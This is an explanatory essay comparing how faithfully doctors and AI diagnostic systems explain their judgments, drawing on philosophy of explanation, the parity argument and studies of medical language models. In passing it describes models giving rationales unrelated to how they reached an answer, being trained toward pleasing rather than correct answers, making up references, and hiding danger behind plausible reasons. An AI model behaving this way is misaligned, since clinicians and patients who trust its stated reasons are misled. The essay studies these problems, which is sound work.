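# Doctors' after-the-fact explanations of diagnoses, and what they imply for the rationales AI gives

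## What an explanation of a diagnosis can be right or wrong about

Doctors explain their diagnoses to patients, colleagues, students and sometimes courts, often in notes they write after deciding. AI systems that suggest diagnoses now produce explanations too, and critics object that these may have little to do with how the system reached its answer. The same doubt applies to doctors' explanations. An invented case can show what this doubt does and doesn't cover.

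A 58-year-old man arrives in an emergency department short of breath. He sits hunched and grey-faced with one hand against his ribs, just like a man the doctor treated the week before, who turned out to have a pulmonary embolism, a blood clot stuck in an artery of the lung. Within seconds she thinks the new patient has one too. Nobody has yet taken his pulse or looked at his legs, and she is sure enough that neither check would change her mind. An hour later she writes in her note that pulmonary embolism is the likely diagnosis, citing a heart rate of 112, a swollen and tender left calf, and a Wells score of 7.5.

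The Wells score is a checklist for judging how likely a pulmonary embolism (PE) is before any scan. Under *Suspected PE*, a summary from NICE, the body that writes clinical guidance for England's health service, a score above 4 means "PE likely", and the patient should have a scan of the lung arteries at once, or treatment while he waits for it. This patient gets 1.5 points for a heart rate over 100, 3 for a swollen leg with pain over the deep veins, and 3 for the item "an alternative diagnosis is less likely than PE", which is the doctor's opinion. The opinion does not change his category, since he would score 4.5 without it. If his calf were normal, it would, because he would score 4.5 with the opinion and 1.5 without it. *Diagnosis of Pulmonary Embolism*, a 2024 review, recommends such scores for their objective variables, while a 2026 review, *Risk Stratification in Cardiovascular Medicine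 for Prognostic Assessment and Therapeutic Decision‐Making*, lists the subjective item as a notable limitation, because two doctors may score the same patient differently. To someone reading the note, the score looks like evidence independent of the doctor's opinion, even though that opinion supplied 40% of this patient's points.

The scan will all but settle whether the diagnosis is correct. A colleague can judge from the chart, without meeting the doctor, whether the findings support it. But the findings did not produce the diagnosis in this case, since she had the diagnosis before she had the findings. Faithfulness concerns only what produced the diagnosis, which can't be inferred from whether the diagnosis is correct or whether the findings support it.

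| Do the cited findings support embolism? | Did they produce the diagnosis? | How it could happen |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | She takes the pulse, examines the calf, adds up the score, and only then thinks of embolism |
| Yes | No | She recognises last week's patient and cites the pulse and the calf |
| No | Yes | She mistakes a sore throat and nausea for signs of embolism, and cites them |
| No | No | She recognises last week's patient and cites the sore throat and nausea |

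The scan can show a clot or no clot in every row, which makes eight combinations. *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Phillips, Hahn and colleagues, 2021), a report from the US standards agency NIST, makes the same distinction for machines. "Decision accuracy" is whether the system's judgment is correct, and "explanation accuracy" is whether the explanation correctly reflects how the system reached it.

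### Faithful, plausible, justified

An explanation is faithful if it correctly reports what produced the judgment, and plausible if a reader finds it convincing. The usual wording in language-model research comes from *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020), which defines faithfulness as how accurately an explanation "reflects the true reasoning process of the model" and plausibility as how convincing it is to people. *From Plausible to Actionable* (Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues, 2026) uses nearly the same definitions for the explanations that current models write about their own answers, and points out that plausibility depends on the reader. Technical vocabulary may persuade a patient where a doctor would spot the flaw. The embolism note would persuade most doctors, because its findings are the ones they would expect to see.

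Nobody can therefore judge an explanation's faithfulness by reading it, as Jacovi and Goldberg pointed out. A reader who understood the model well enough to tell would not need an explanation, so readers end up rating plausibility. A useful explanation can also be unfaithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a program that highlights random content words whenever its answer is right and random punctuation marks whenever it is wrong. People would make better decisions with this program because the more convincing highlights accompany the right answers, but the highlights have nothing to do with how the program works. A doctor's note can likewise help the next doctor treat the patient well and still be wrong about how the first doctor reached the diagnosis.

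Jacovi and Goldberg also advised against treating faithfulness as all or nothing. Any explanation simpler than the process it describes leaves something out, so a critic can always find a case where the two differ. In practice, an explanation needs to be faithful enough for its use, and the same standard should apply to doctors. Suppose the doctor in the case were a little less sure of herself, and would have dropped the idea of embolism if the pulse had been 70 and the calf normal. She would still have thought of embolism because of last week's patient, but the findings would be part of the reason she kept to it. Her note would then be partly faithful, though it would leave out where the idea came from.

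A justification is the evidence and argument that support a conclusion, whoever reached it and however they did. The pulse and the calf justify a suspicion of embolism even if the doctor reached it by tossing a coin. But a justification, unlike a faithful explanation, need not help us predict what the person would do in another case. *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations in Medical AI* (Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring, 2026) gives the example of a manager who turns down a proposal to improve an organisation's technical systems. He cites a lack of money, which is real and a good reason to refuse, but he is actually worried about what the change would do to his own job, and would still refuse if the money turned up. Similarly, a student who reads the embolism note and concludes that this doctor goes by pulse and calf will wrongly expect her not to suspect an embolism when the next grey, hunched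 man comes in with a pulse of 70.

### Honest but false

If the doctor sincerely believes that the pulse and the calf led her to embolism, she is confabulating, which means giving a false account of her own reasons without intending to deceive. She is lying if she remembers that last week's patient made her think of embolism but cites the pulse and the calf to satisfy an auditor.

Hirstein's *Introduction*, the opening chapter of a 2009 collection on confabulation, traces the word to German neurologists of the early 1900s, who used it for the false memories of patients with amnesia. Others later extended it to patients who deny that they are paralysed or blind, and to healthy people. One researcher defined it briefly as "honest lying", but Hirstein reports no agreed definition. In his own, a person confabulates when they claim something and confidently believe it, but the thought is ill-grounded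 and they do not know this but should. The claim need not be false. Bortolotti (2017), in *Stranger than Fiction*, also prefers "ill-grounded" to "false", because someone with no access to the evidence may be right by accident, though she adds that most confabulations do turn out false. A lucky guess about one's own reasons would still be a correct report of them, so a discussion of faithfulness should use the narrower meaning of a sincere account that is false.

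Bortolotti distinguishes explanation from justification with an example of three shoppers choosing among four identical pairs of stockings. Each takes the pair on the far right and says it was the brightest. Sylvia chose it because she thought it was the brightest, so her explanation is true even though her belief about the stockings is false. Roberto chose it because of its position but does not know this, so his answer is a confabulation. Swati also chose by position, but she hears "Why did you choose it?" as a request for a good reason, so she is trying to justify her choice rather than report what caused it. Her justification is a bad one because the pairs are identical.

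All three have counterparts in medicine. A doctor who misreads the monitor and reasons from a fast pulse that the patient does not have resembles Sylvia. The doctor in the embolism case resembles Roberto if she believes her own note. But she resembles Swati if she regards a note as the place to set out the grounds for a diagnosis, because then she has made no claim about what went on in her head. This makes it hard to show from notes alone that doctors explain their diagnoses unfaithfully. It doesn't fully clear them, because other people read notes as evidence of thinking. Gruppen (2016), in *Clinical Reasoning*, lists the summary a trainee writes after seeing a patient among the established methods of assessing how well that trainee reasons.

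### Three meanings of "post-hoc"

"Post-hoc" is Latin for "after this", and a post-hoc explanation is simply one given after the judgment it explains, though the term is often used as a criticism. A doctor who adds up a clinical score, concludes that the patient has an embolism and writes this down an hour later has given a true post-hoc explanation. A doctor who makes the same diagnosis because the patient resembles one she saw last week, but then gives a different reason, has made up her explanation, whether or not she believes it. Both explanations came after the judgment, so a reader cannot use the timing to decide which one to believe.

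Researchers in explainable AI, which tries to make AI systems understandable, use the word "explanation" for a technique in which a second method approximates a model nobody can follow, using only the model's inputs and outputs. Phillips and colleagues describe a common one, LIME. Given an image such as a chest X-ray, LIME divides it into patches, blacks out different combinations of them, and records how the model's output changes. It then fits a simple formula to the results and reports which patches affected the output most. Similarly, an outsider could give a doctor many altered versions of a chart and work out from her answers what she was basing them on, without her having to explain anything. Such approximations have a built-in limit. Hatherley and colleagues quote the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, who argues that an explanation that matched the model completely would be the model,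 so nobody would need the original.

Part of the confusion goes back to *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016), which divided the ways of understanding a model into transparency, which shows how the model works, and post-hoc interpretation, which gives other useful information about what it did. Lipton classed people's spoken explanations of their own decisions as post-hoc, along with the heat maps that researchers draw for neural networks. He wrote that people may make decisions by one process and explain them by another.

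The rationale that a language model writes for its own diagnosis is not post-hoc in the technical sense, since the same system produces both the answer and the reasons. It may not look post-hoc in the plain sense either, because many models write out their reasoning step by step, in a "chain of thought", before giving the answer. But a model may reach its answer before it writes those steps. *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (Agarwal, Tanneru and Lakkaraju, 2024) describes tests in which researchers cut the chain of thought short or insert mistakes into it. If the model still gives the same answer, it had probably reached that answer before writing the steps. Experiments are needed to find out how AI's medical rationales do on such tests.

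### Recognition, analysis and stopping too soon

According to the dual-process account, diagnosis combines fast recognition with slow, deliberate analysis. Eva (2004), in *What every teacher needs to know about clinical reasoning*, demonstrates the difference on his readers. He opens with a woman of 43 who wakes up breathless, with chest pain, a recent sore throat and several days of coughing up blood. The reader has to weigh the findings. Breathlessness fits both pneumonia and embolism, the sore throat favours pneumonia, and the blood favours embolism. In the formal version of this analysis, the doctor starts from how common each disease is among such patients and adjusts for each finding. If one patient in five has an embolism, the odds are 1 to 4; a finding three times as common with an embolism as without one raises them to 3 to 4, or about 43%. Eva later repeats the case, and the reader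 now knows the likely diagnoses at once, having seen the patient before. Doctors recognise diseases in the same way, but the match with earlier patients is usually partial and the doctor is often unaware of making it. She can recount a deliberate analysis, but not a match she never noticed. Eva thinks that both kinds of thinking probably contribute to every diagnosis. Norman, Pelaccia and colleagues (2024), in *Dual process models of clinical reasoning*, doubt that the two are independent processes and dispute the common view that errors come from the fast one.

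Premature closure is accepting a diagnosis before checking it adequately and ceasing to consider others. The doctor would be guilty of it if, having thought of embolism, she never asked about fever or listened for signs of pneumonia. A doctor who recognises an embolism in three seconds has not closed prematurely if she spends the next hour trying to prove herself wrong, but one who works slowly through a checklist has if she stops at the first disease that fits. Eva connects premature closure with the lack of an analytic check. An explanation can be faithful even when the doctor closed prematurely, since she could truthfully write that the patient looked like last week's embolism and that the doctor looked no further. But a doctor who has stopped looking may have little to put in her note except findings that agree with her, which will make the note more convincing.

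### One standard or two

Agarwal and colleagues call for faithful explanations when the stakes are high. Medicine is one of their main examples, since a doctor who accepts an unfaithful explanation without checking it may give the wrong treatment. Phillips and colleagues make explanation accuracy one of four principles for explainable AI systems. They apply the same principles to people, noting that physicians, like judges and forensic scientists, often have to explain their judgments, and conclude that people's explanations of their own decisions are largely unreliable. They also report that some want machines to meet a much higher standard than people, while others are content if machines do as well. Hatherley and colleagues, who defend AI's approximate explanations, see no clear reason for the higher standard.

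It is a factual question whether anyone holds doctors' explanations to the standard of faithfulness that researchers propose for AI, and a moral question whether doctors and AI should be held to the same standard. If they should, that could mean lowering the standard for AI or raising it for doctors.

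## The case for asking no more of AI than of doctors

Those who want one standard for doctors and AI mostly want critics to ask less of AI. They make two arguments, often together. The argument from parity is that we trust human decision-makers even though they explain themselves poorly, so we should ask no more of AI. The argument from performance is that explanations are secondary for humans and AI alike, and that if a system does well in proper tests, doctors may use it without knowing how it works, as they do with many drugs.

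### The parity argument

*Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* (Zerilli, Knott and colleagues, 2018) made the parity argument about decisions in general, including those of courts, banks and government offices. Its four authors, from philosophy, computer science and law at the University of Otago in New Zealand, were responding to official proposals that AI systems should reveal how they work. For example, a UK House of Lords committee had reported in 2018 that nobody should deploy an AI system with a substantial impact on a person's life unless it could give "a full and satisfactory explanation" of its decisions. The committee admitted that full technical transparency might be impossible for some systems, but it wanted something close to it in medicine, law and finance, where it thought regulators should be able to require more transparent systems even if they were less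 accurate.

No human decision-maker could pass such a test, Zerilli and colleagues replied. Their reasoning runs roughly like this:

1. People often can't tell what moved them to a decision, and the reasons they give afterwards may be rationalisations.
2. We accept people as decision-makers anyway, and find the reasons they give good enough.
3. AI systems are no more opaque than people, or can at least offer explanations of the kind people offer.
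4. The standard of transparency should depend on what is at stake in a decision, whoever or whatever makes it.
5. So we should not demand more transparency of AI than of people who make the same decisions.

The evidence for the first step comes mainly from lending and law. Zerilli and colleagues quote a researcher who thinks human credit checkers decide largely in the first few seconds, so that a well-groomed young applicant does better than an unshaven one. A judge who has already settled on the fair outcome may search the precedents for one that supports it. A sentencing judge can list the weight she gave to each factor the law tells her to consider, but how she arrived at those weights stays hidden. None of this evidence is about doctors, so applying the argument to diagnosis requires evidence from elsewhere.

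Most of the dispute has been about the fourth step. Hill, in *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, rejects it because he thinks AI's hidden processes are less stable and less safe than people's. Zerilli and colleagues had considered other objections. One is that a single algorithm may be used to decide millions of cases. They reply that a supreme court may do the same, and that they would hold both to a high standard because the stakes are high. Another is that nobody can sack or imprison an algorithm. They think we threaten people with such penalties only because people have motives that lead them astray, which a machine lacks. This reply looks weaker now than it did in 2018, because developers train many language models by rewarding answers that people or grading programs like, which can push a model towards answers that please rather than answers that are right.

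### Beliefs and goals

The third step sounds implausible if transparency means being able to follow the calculations. Zerilli and colleagues concede that deep neural networks, which learn from examples their own way of making decisions, are harder to follow than older programs. But we don't ask doctors for their calculations either. To describe what we do ask for, Zerilli and colleagues use the philosopher Daniel Dennett's distinction between three ways of explaining what a thing does.

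We can explain a chess computer's next move in three ways. From what Dennett called the physical stance, we explain it by the currents in the computer's circuits. From the design stance, we explain it by the program. From the intentional stance, we treat the computer as a player who knows the rules and wants to win, and explain the move as the best way to protect its queen. Zerilli, in *Explaining machine learning decisions*, a later paper of his own, quotes Dennett's definition of the intentional stance as interpreting a thing's behaviour by "treating it as if it were a rational agent" with beliefs and desires. The thing need not really have any. We adopt the stance because it lets us predict and understand behaviour that would otherwise take an impossible amount of work to explain.

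The same three stances apply to the doctor who suspected an embolism in the breathless man. A physical explanation would describe chemical signals between her neurons, and a design explanation would describe how her visual system matches a face and posture to ones she has seen before. A colleague who asks "Why embolism?" expects to hear instead that she believed a fast pulse and a swollen calf made a clot likely, and wanted to catch it before it killed the patient.

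According to Zerilli and colleagues, such explanations leave a great deal out, and should. People want to know why one thing happened rather than another, and they want only the main factors. Explanations are also part of a conversation, which has its own rules. Zerilli and colleagues cite the philosopher Paul Grice's maxims, which include saying only what is necessary and relevant. A printout of a neural network's weights would be neither. They therefore argue that AI systems should explain decisions much as people do, and they borrow four kinds of explanation from a 2018 paper by Binns and co-authors on whether people find decisions by algorithms just. A car insurer's system, for example, could report how much each factor counted, how it had classified similar drivers, or what happened to one comparable customer. It could also tell a driver what would have changed the result, for instance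 that he would have had the cheapest rate if he had done no more than 10% of his driving at night.

A diagnostic system could offer a similar explanation, such as that it would have ranked pneumonia above embolism if the pulse had been 70 and the calf normal. This doesn't describe the system's inner workings, but it is a factual claim about the system, and anyone with access can check it by changing those two findings and running the case again. Doctors and patients can therefore stop demanding to see inside the system and still demand that its explanations be faithful, meaning correct about what the answer depended on.

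In his later paper Zerilli makes this a condition. He separates three demands on an explanation of AI: that it be complete, that it be true to how the system computes its answers, and that the person affected can understand it. He would often drop the first two. He thinks people can often judge whether a decision was justified if the explanation is in terms of something like beliefs and goals and lets them track the system's behaviour. The doctor's note in the embolism case is in those terms, but it would mislead anyone who used it to predict when she would suspect a clot. If rationalisations like hers are common, as the parity argument assumes, then many of the human explanations that were supposed to set the standard do not meet it.

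The argument also may not suit diagnosis. Zerilli and colleagues base it on "practical reason", which justifies actions, and contrast this with the reasoning that justifies beliefs. Their examples are decisions such as granting bail or buying a house, where a few sentences naming the decisive factor are usually enough. Ordering a scan is an action, but "this man has a clot in his lung" is a belief, and other people will rely on it. A defender could fairly answer that doctors diagnose in order to treat. Still, a doctor who takes over the patient needs to know which findings the diagnosis rests on, not only the decisive one, so that she can drop it if one of them turns out to be a mistake.

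### The argument in medicine

Hatherley and colleagues applied the parity argument to medical AI in the *Hastings Center Report*, a bioethics journal, in February 2026. They defend approximations such as LIME, which blacks out parts of an image, and heat maps, which colour the areas that mattered most. Cynthia Rudin thinks such approximations must misdescribe the original model, and she also objects that a heat map explains nothing "except where the network is looking". Boris Babic and co-authors called these explanations "fool's gold". They argue that the methods supply rationalisations, which satisfy a doctor's wish to question the system but leave her with only an "ersatz" understanding of it. One experiment seems to support them, since the methods produced reassuring explanations even for untrained models. An untrained model has learned nothing, so any sense the explanation makes must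 come from the method or the reader.

Hatherley and colleagues reply that human experts' explanations often do not match the process by which they reached their judgments, "yet we confidently rely on them regardless". Critics also object that approximate explanations can be biased or encourage too much confidence. Hatherley and colleagues respond that human explanations can have both faults, and doctors still rely on them when lives are at stake.

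Hatherley and colleagues support their sentence about experts by citing the 2018 paper by Zerilli and colleagues, which discusses loan officers and judges. The claim may well be true of doctors, but they offer no new evidence for extending it to medicine. It also blurs the distinction between how a doctor's brain works and which findings affected her diagnosis. Hatherley and colleagues write of the expert's "mechanistic reasoning process", but no doctor's explanation matches the mechanism in her brain, since she can't observe it. Her patients and colleagues have never asked for that, though they might reasonably mind if she cited the calf when it made no difference to her diagnosis.

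Hatherley and colleagues make a stronger argument about the uses of approximate explanations. Scientists learn a great deal from models that are strictly false, such as idealisations and simulations, and an approximate account of an AI system could be useful in the same way. They cite an experiment in which explanations helped people predict how a model's output would change when the input changed, and a study in which heat maps made radiologists more accurate. They argue that a doctor who can predict the system in this way has some causal understanding of it and can better judge how far to trust it. This seems right, but it applies only to explanations that are at least partly faithful. An explanation that cited factors that did not affect the output would make the doctor's predictions worse. Hatherley and colleagues concede in a note that insincere justifications "cannot be reliably action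 guiding".

Their defence doesn't automatically apply to the reasons a language model writes for its own diagnosis. LIME builds its explanation from a model's responses to altered inputs, which ties the explanation to the model's behaviour, however loosely. A language model writes its reasons the same way it writes any other text, without checking them against what would have changed its diagnosis. The reasons could be accurate, but someone would have to check them against the model's behaviour.

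### Could AI be the easier one to read?

In April 2025 the Oxford bioethicist Zohny suggested in *Are 'AI doctors' becoming more transparent than human ones?* that AI may be overtaking doctors in transparency. His example was AMIE, a Google system built on a language model that holds clinical conversations and plans a patient's care over several visits. One part of AMIE talks to the patient, while another works out what to do next and writes down its concerns, the options and the factors for and against each. AMIE also cites clinical guidelines for its recommendations. For a suspected phaeochromocytoma, a rare tumour of the adrenal gland, it cited a numbered NICE guideline that any doctor could read.

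Zohny calls this "reasoning transparency" and distinguishes it from transparency about internal processing, which AMIE lacks. He compares it to hearing a person explain her thinking. Doctors can do this too, but much of their judgment is fast and intuitive, and they are less systematic about explaining it. In a blinded comparison on simulated patients, reviewers found that 89% to 93% of AMIE's treatment recommendations followed guidelines, depending on the visit, compared with 75% to 81% for primary care doctors. For themselves or their family, the reviewers preferred AMIE's plan in 42% of cases and the doctor's in 8%, and had no preference in the other half.

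These figures show that AMIE's plans were good, at least by the guidelines and with simulated patients, but not that the written reasoning produced them. Citing work by the AI company Anthropic, Zohny grants that a model's answer may depend on cues left out of its written reasoning, and that some of AMIE's deliberation may be justification written after the fact. He suggests that the citations may deserve more weight than the appearance of deliberation, since a doctor can look up the guideline and see whether it supports the advice. That is sensible, but a guideline can justify the advice however AMIE arrived at it. AMIE's advice may therefore be easier to check than a doctor's even if its explanations are no more faithful to how it reached its conclusions.

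Zohny's case also poses a problem for the parity argument. Zerilli and colleagues thought a double standard would probably be justified if AI became significantly more accurate and less discriminatory than people, because regulators could then write rules to get the best out of AI. They saw no such case for stricter rules on explanation, partly because nobody, as far as they knew, had argued that AI could be more transparent than people. Zohny has now argued something close to that. If he is right, regulators have grounds, by Zerilli and colleagues' own reasoning, to ask more of AI's explanations than of a doctor's.

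### Drugs that worked before anyone knew how

The argument from performance does not depend on how well doctors or AI systems explain their decisions. Da Silva (2023), in *Explainability, Public Reason, and Medical Artificial Intelligence*, points out that doctors have long prescribed paracetamol, aspirin and lithium without knowing precisely how they work. The aspirin and lithium examples come from the philosopher Alex John London, who argued in 2019 against making explainability a general requirement for medical AI. Da Silva writes that nobody would give up paracetamol because its mechanism isn't fully understood, since the loss to patients would be too great. He thinks we should feel the same about a well-tested AI system that could do as much good.

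Medical history supports putting tests before explanations. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy for breast cancer, on the theory that removing as much tissue as possible would make the cancer less likely to return. The theory was clear and plausible, but clinical trials eventually showed that it was false. Women had more tissue removed than necessary because their surgeons trusted it. The surgeons would have found out sooner if they had cared less about mechanism and more about comparing results.

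The drug analogy has a limit, though, because not knowing how a drug works is different from not knowing one's own reasons for prescribing it. Doctors may not know how lithium steadies a patient's mood, but a psychiatrist can know that she prescribed it because the patient has bipolar disorder and trials have shown that lithium helps. Her explanation of the prescription can then be completely faithful. Da Silva overlooks this difference when he includes the drugs under what he calls "the argument from the limitations of human reasoning". The analogy supports using an AI system whose workings nobody understands, but not one that misreports its reasons, because a drug doesn't give reasons at all.

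Da Silva wants institutional review in place of explanations. In countries like Britain and Canada, a medical AI tool has often gone through clinical trials, research ethics boards and a regulator's review of safety and effectiveness before it reaches a patient. A public health system may then assess whether it is worth the money, and doctors who use it remain subject to professional guidelines and the law of negligence. Da Silva admits that some tools escape these checks, and that critics often find the evidence required too weak. He would strengthen the checks with independent audits after a tool goes on sale and, for now, a higher bar before sale for tools that keep learning from new data. He limits his defence to lower-risk AI.

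Da Silva is mainly answering the philosopher Jocelyn Maclure, who accepts that human minds are opaque but denies that this excuses opaque AI. Maclure argues that a single judge or doctor may reason badly, but works within institutions that make people give reasons and let others challenge them, and that algorithms have no comparable institutions around them. Da Silva replies that the institutions that approve drugs and devices can do this for AI too. A regulator can give public reasons for allowing a tool, such as its results in trials, even if no one can explain how the tool reaches its answers.

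Da Silva illustrates this with an imaginary tool that has met high standards in varied populations, continues to meet them on new data, and gives patients better long-term results than the average doctor did before. Then someone applies SHAP, a method that estimates how much each input contributed to an output, and gets a bizarre explanation of the tool's recommendations. Da Silva would investigate but keep the tool on the market. Few patients who had done well with it would disagree, though much depends on how varied the tests were. The bizarre explanation might come from a fault in SHAP, or it might be the first sign that the tool relies on something peculiar to the places where it was tested.

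Test results also don't show whether a system is right about a particular patient. Suppose a system has been right about 950 out of 1,000 breathless patients, and it now indicates an embolism in a man whose doctor believes he has pneumonia. She knows the system is right 95% of the time, but not whether this man is one of the other 5%. If the system's explanation cites his swollen calf, and she knows the calf has been swollen for ten years, she has some reason to think he is. But she has that reason only if the explanation is faithful. If the output depended on his heart rate instead, the old swelling is no reason to doubt it, and the explanation has misled her into overruling a system that was probably right.

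Doctors pass examinations and obtain a licence, but they do not usually go through anything like a drug trial. Zerilli and colleagues call checks such as examinations and licences accreditation, which they distinguish from auditing a decision-maker's results. They would require both for sensitive work such as medical screening, whether a person or a machine does it. Anyone who thinks performance should settle the matter for AI should also want to know how often a particular doctor is right when suspecting an embolism.

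### When a good record is not enough

Holm (2023), in *On the Justified Use of AI Decision Support in Evidence-Based Medicine*, names the two sides. On the Validation View, a doctor is justified in using an AI system's output if the system has passed the safety and reliability tests we set for drugs and devices. On the Explanation View, she is justified in using an opaque system's output only if she receives an explanation that lets her understand why the system produced it. The two views conflict over any opaque system that has passed its tests but comes with no such explanation.

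Holm, a philosopher at the University of Copenhagen, defends the Explanation View. He accepts that current explanations have faults. A heat map may highlight part of a lung without indicating what the system detected there, and the doctor will probably assume it was whatever she would have looked for herself. He thinks adding text to the map would help. He answers the charge that approximations can't be real explanations by comparing them to the ideal gas law, which describes no actual gas exactly but still helps people understand how gases behave. He admits that explanations of AI don't yet meet the standard of a well-tested scientific model, but thinks it is too early to assume they never will.

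Holm's main argument is about what doctors owe to patients. Evidence-based medicine, as its founders described it, combines the best research with the doctor's expertise and the patient's values, and in shared decision-making doctor and patient weigh the options together. Holm takes an example from other authors in which an opaque system ranks treatments for a woman with breast cancer. It recommends removing both breasts and lists the expected side effects. She will want to know why this is better than a smaller operation, and her doctor can say only that the system is usually right. Holm doesn't think that gives her enough to decide.

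It isn't clear that a woman choosing between cancer operations needs to know how an AI system ranked them. She may instead need a justification, which would cover how long women like her live after each operation, how often the cancer comes back, and how certain these figures are. If trials provide the answers, her doctor can pass them on without knowing how the system reached its ranking. An explanation of the system's output is essential when the recommendation goes beyond what the trials support, because the doctor then has only the output and can't tell whether it reflects something about this woman or an accident of the data. Da Silva would add that the rules of informed consent don't require doctors to explain how lithium works. He would tell the patient that the system is opaque and let her choose.

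Holm allows that a doctor may sometimes be justified in relying on a system simply because it has tested well, and he asks for an explanation only where patient and doctor should decide together. He also observes that no prediction, however accurate, can settle what to do, since that depends on what the patient cares about. A woman might refuse a treatment because it would end an activity that gives her life much of its meaning. Holm writes about AI, but his requirement applies equally to doctors. If a surgeon recommended removing both breasts and could say only that her hunches were usually right, the patient could object for the same reason.

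### Accepted, or only familiar?

Both arguments rely on what medicine already accepts, but the reasons for that acceptance differ. Doctors use paracetamol because tests have shown that it works. It is less clear why we accept doctors' explanations, and some of the possible reasons would not justify accepting them.

We may accept doctors' after-the-fact explanations because we had no choice. Until recently, only a person could give a diagnosis, and no one could rerun a doctor's thinking with a different pulse reading to see if her answer changed. With an AI system, someone often can. We tolerated a defect that nobody could detect or repair, but that gives us little reason to tolerate it where we can do both.

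We may instead accept doctors' explanations because we think they are true. Zerilli and colleagues suspect that people demand so much of AI because they overestimate how transparent human decision-makers are. If so, the public has accepted doctors' explanations in the belief that they were faithful, and might object if it learned otherwise. The more the first step of the parity argument surprises people, the less their past acceptance supports the second step.

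People also don't seem to be strict about the reasons they accept. Zerilli and colleagues describe a 1978 experiment in which people were more willing to let a stranger push into the queue for a photocopier if she added "because I have to make copies", which is no reason, since everybody in the queue had to make copies. They use it to argue that committees, where members must justify themselves to each other, don't necessarily decide better than individuals. The experiment is equally a reason to doubt that an explanation is good just because people are content with it.

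A more respectable possibility is that we trust doctors mainly for reasons other than their explanations. Zohny mentions training, professional norms and a willingness to answer questions. In the embolism case, the scan will also expose any mistake. Such checks would make our tolerance of doctors' explanations reasonable, but they would justify the same tolerance for an AI system only where it had checks as good. On this view, the parity argument depends on the argument from performance.

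The comparison between doctors and AI survives the charge of mere familiarity. If a hospital turns away an AI system because the system's explanations may be unfaithful, its patients will go to doctors whose explanations may also be unfaithful, and who may be wrong more often. Da Silva remarks that when the problem is poor human performance, "more human action is an unusual solution". The argument depends on how doctors and the system compare in how often they are right and how often the reasons they give are the reasons they had. It doesn't require doctors' explanations to be adequate. It also counts only against keeping AI out, so a hospital that lets the system in can still ask for better explanations from both the system and its doctors.

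## The case for asking more of AI than of doctors

People who want AI to explain itself better than doctors do can accept that doctors often misreport their own reasons. They only need to identify a relevant difference between doctors and AI, because without one the higher standard would be a double standard. Philosophers have suggested several. We may be less familiar with AI's hidden processes than with people's. Engineers can inspect an AI system's inner workings in ways that nobody can inspect a doctor's. A doctor can answer for her own shortcuts more easily than for a machine's. And a person who gives a reason may feel obliged to act consistently with it later.

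### Opaque in a different way

Hill grants Zerilli and colleagues' claim that opaque AI is at least as transparent as people are, but denies that this makes it a mistake to demand more of AI. He argues that we can put up with not seeing how people decide because the processes we can't see are "stable and uniform across humans". They evolved slowly, in similar surroundings, and we have had a long time to learn what they lead to. AI systems change quickly, and developers build them from different data for different purposes, so even if AI is as transparent as people are, its hidden processes give us more to worry about.

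Hill's most vivid example comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who warned that an AI system might carry out a harmless instruction in a strange and disastrous way, such as turning the universe into paperclips. No person would decide to do that, however badly he explained his decisions. An AI system might, and Hill finds it "cold comfort" that it could also offer plausible reasons, because these would hide the danger. His more ordinary example is discrimination, where Zerilli and colleagues answered complaints about biased machines by pointing out that people are biased too. Hill thinks this is a good response to the worry that AI will copy our prejudices, but that it doesn't address the worry that AI will add new ones and new ways of concealing them.

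Hill doesn't discuss medicine, but his argument fits it well. A consultant who takes over from a doctor at the end of a night shift knows what tired people tend to miss, and that someone who has just seen an embolism is likely to suspect another. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (Amoei, Poenaru and Fraser, 2026), a proposal for auditing medical AI, cites research that supports her on both points. In a survey of 6,695 physicians, burnout and fatigue went with more self-reported major errors, and in another study doctors gave too much weight to diagnoses they had met recently. The failures the paper lists for language models are stranger. Models make up references, which the consultant would hardly think to check for in a colleague's work, and the same model may give different answers when it gets an identical case twice.

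But doctors may not know each other's weaknesses as well as this suggests. *The Non-Analytical Basis of Clinical Reasoning* (Norman and Brooks, 1997) reports that dermatologists predicted only 11% to 60% of their colleagues' errors. *Improvement in Medical Expertise Independent of Stable Knowledge* (Norman, Brooks and colleagues, 1988) suggests a reason. It tested 18 doctors, from first-year residents to dermatologists, on 100 slides of common skin conditions. The dermatologists made more mistakes on the slides that residents found hard, so their errors had some pattern. But typical examples made up about the same share of their errors as of the residents'. In a follow-up, general practitioners misdiagnosed 46% of the typical slides that were new to them, but only 31% of those they had seen once, at least four weeks before. If doctors recognise diseases by their likeness to earlier cases,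 they all use the same process but have seen different patients, so they can make mistakes that their colleagues don't expect.

AI models are also less diverse than Hill supposes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared the answers of 71 models to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they picked the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% expected by chance. More accurate models had more errors in common, even when they came from different companies. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports a similar pattern in forecasting, with an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of three leading models, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 for typical human forecasters. If models are this similar, people could learn the habits of the whole class, as Hill says we have done with humans.

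They would still be learning the habits of something unlike a doctor. Zöller, Berger and colleagues (2025), in *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes*, gave 2,133 written cases to physicians and to five models from 2023 and 2024. The models agreed with each other more than with the physicians, especially when both parties were wrong. This supports Hill, but it's also a reason to use AI, because models and physicians can catch each other's errors. When a model left the correct diagnosis off its list of five, an individual physician had it 30% to 38% of the time. When a physician missed it, a model had it about as often or more often.

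Hill is more convincing when he calls AI unstable. *Multiple large language models versus experienced physicians in diagnosing challenging cases* sorted the mistakes that seven models made on difficult stomach and bowel cases. Lack of knowledge accounted for 19% of the mistakes of GPT-3.5 and 32% of those of Gemini 1.0 Pro, but none of those of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a later and stronger model. Its most common mistake was misinterpreting an important clue it had identified. A doctor who had learned to watch for gaps in the older models' knowledge would have been watching for the wrong kind of mistake in Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Doctors change too, but a hospital doesn't replace all of them at once with people who make different mistakes.

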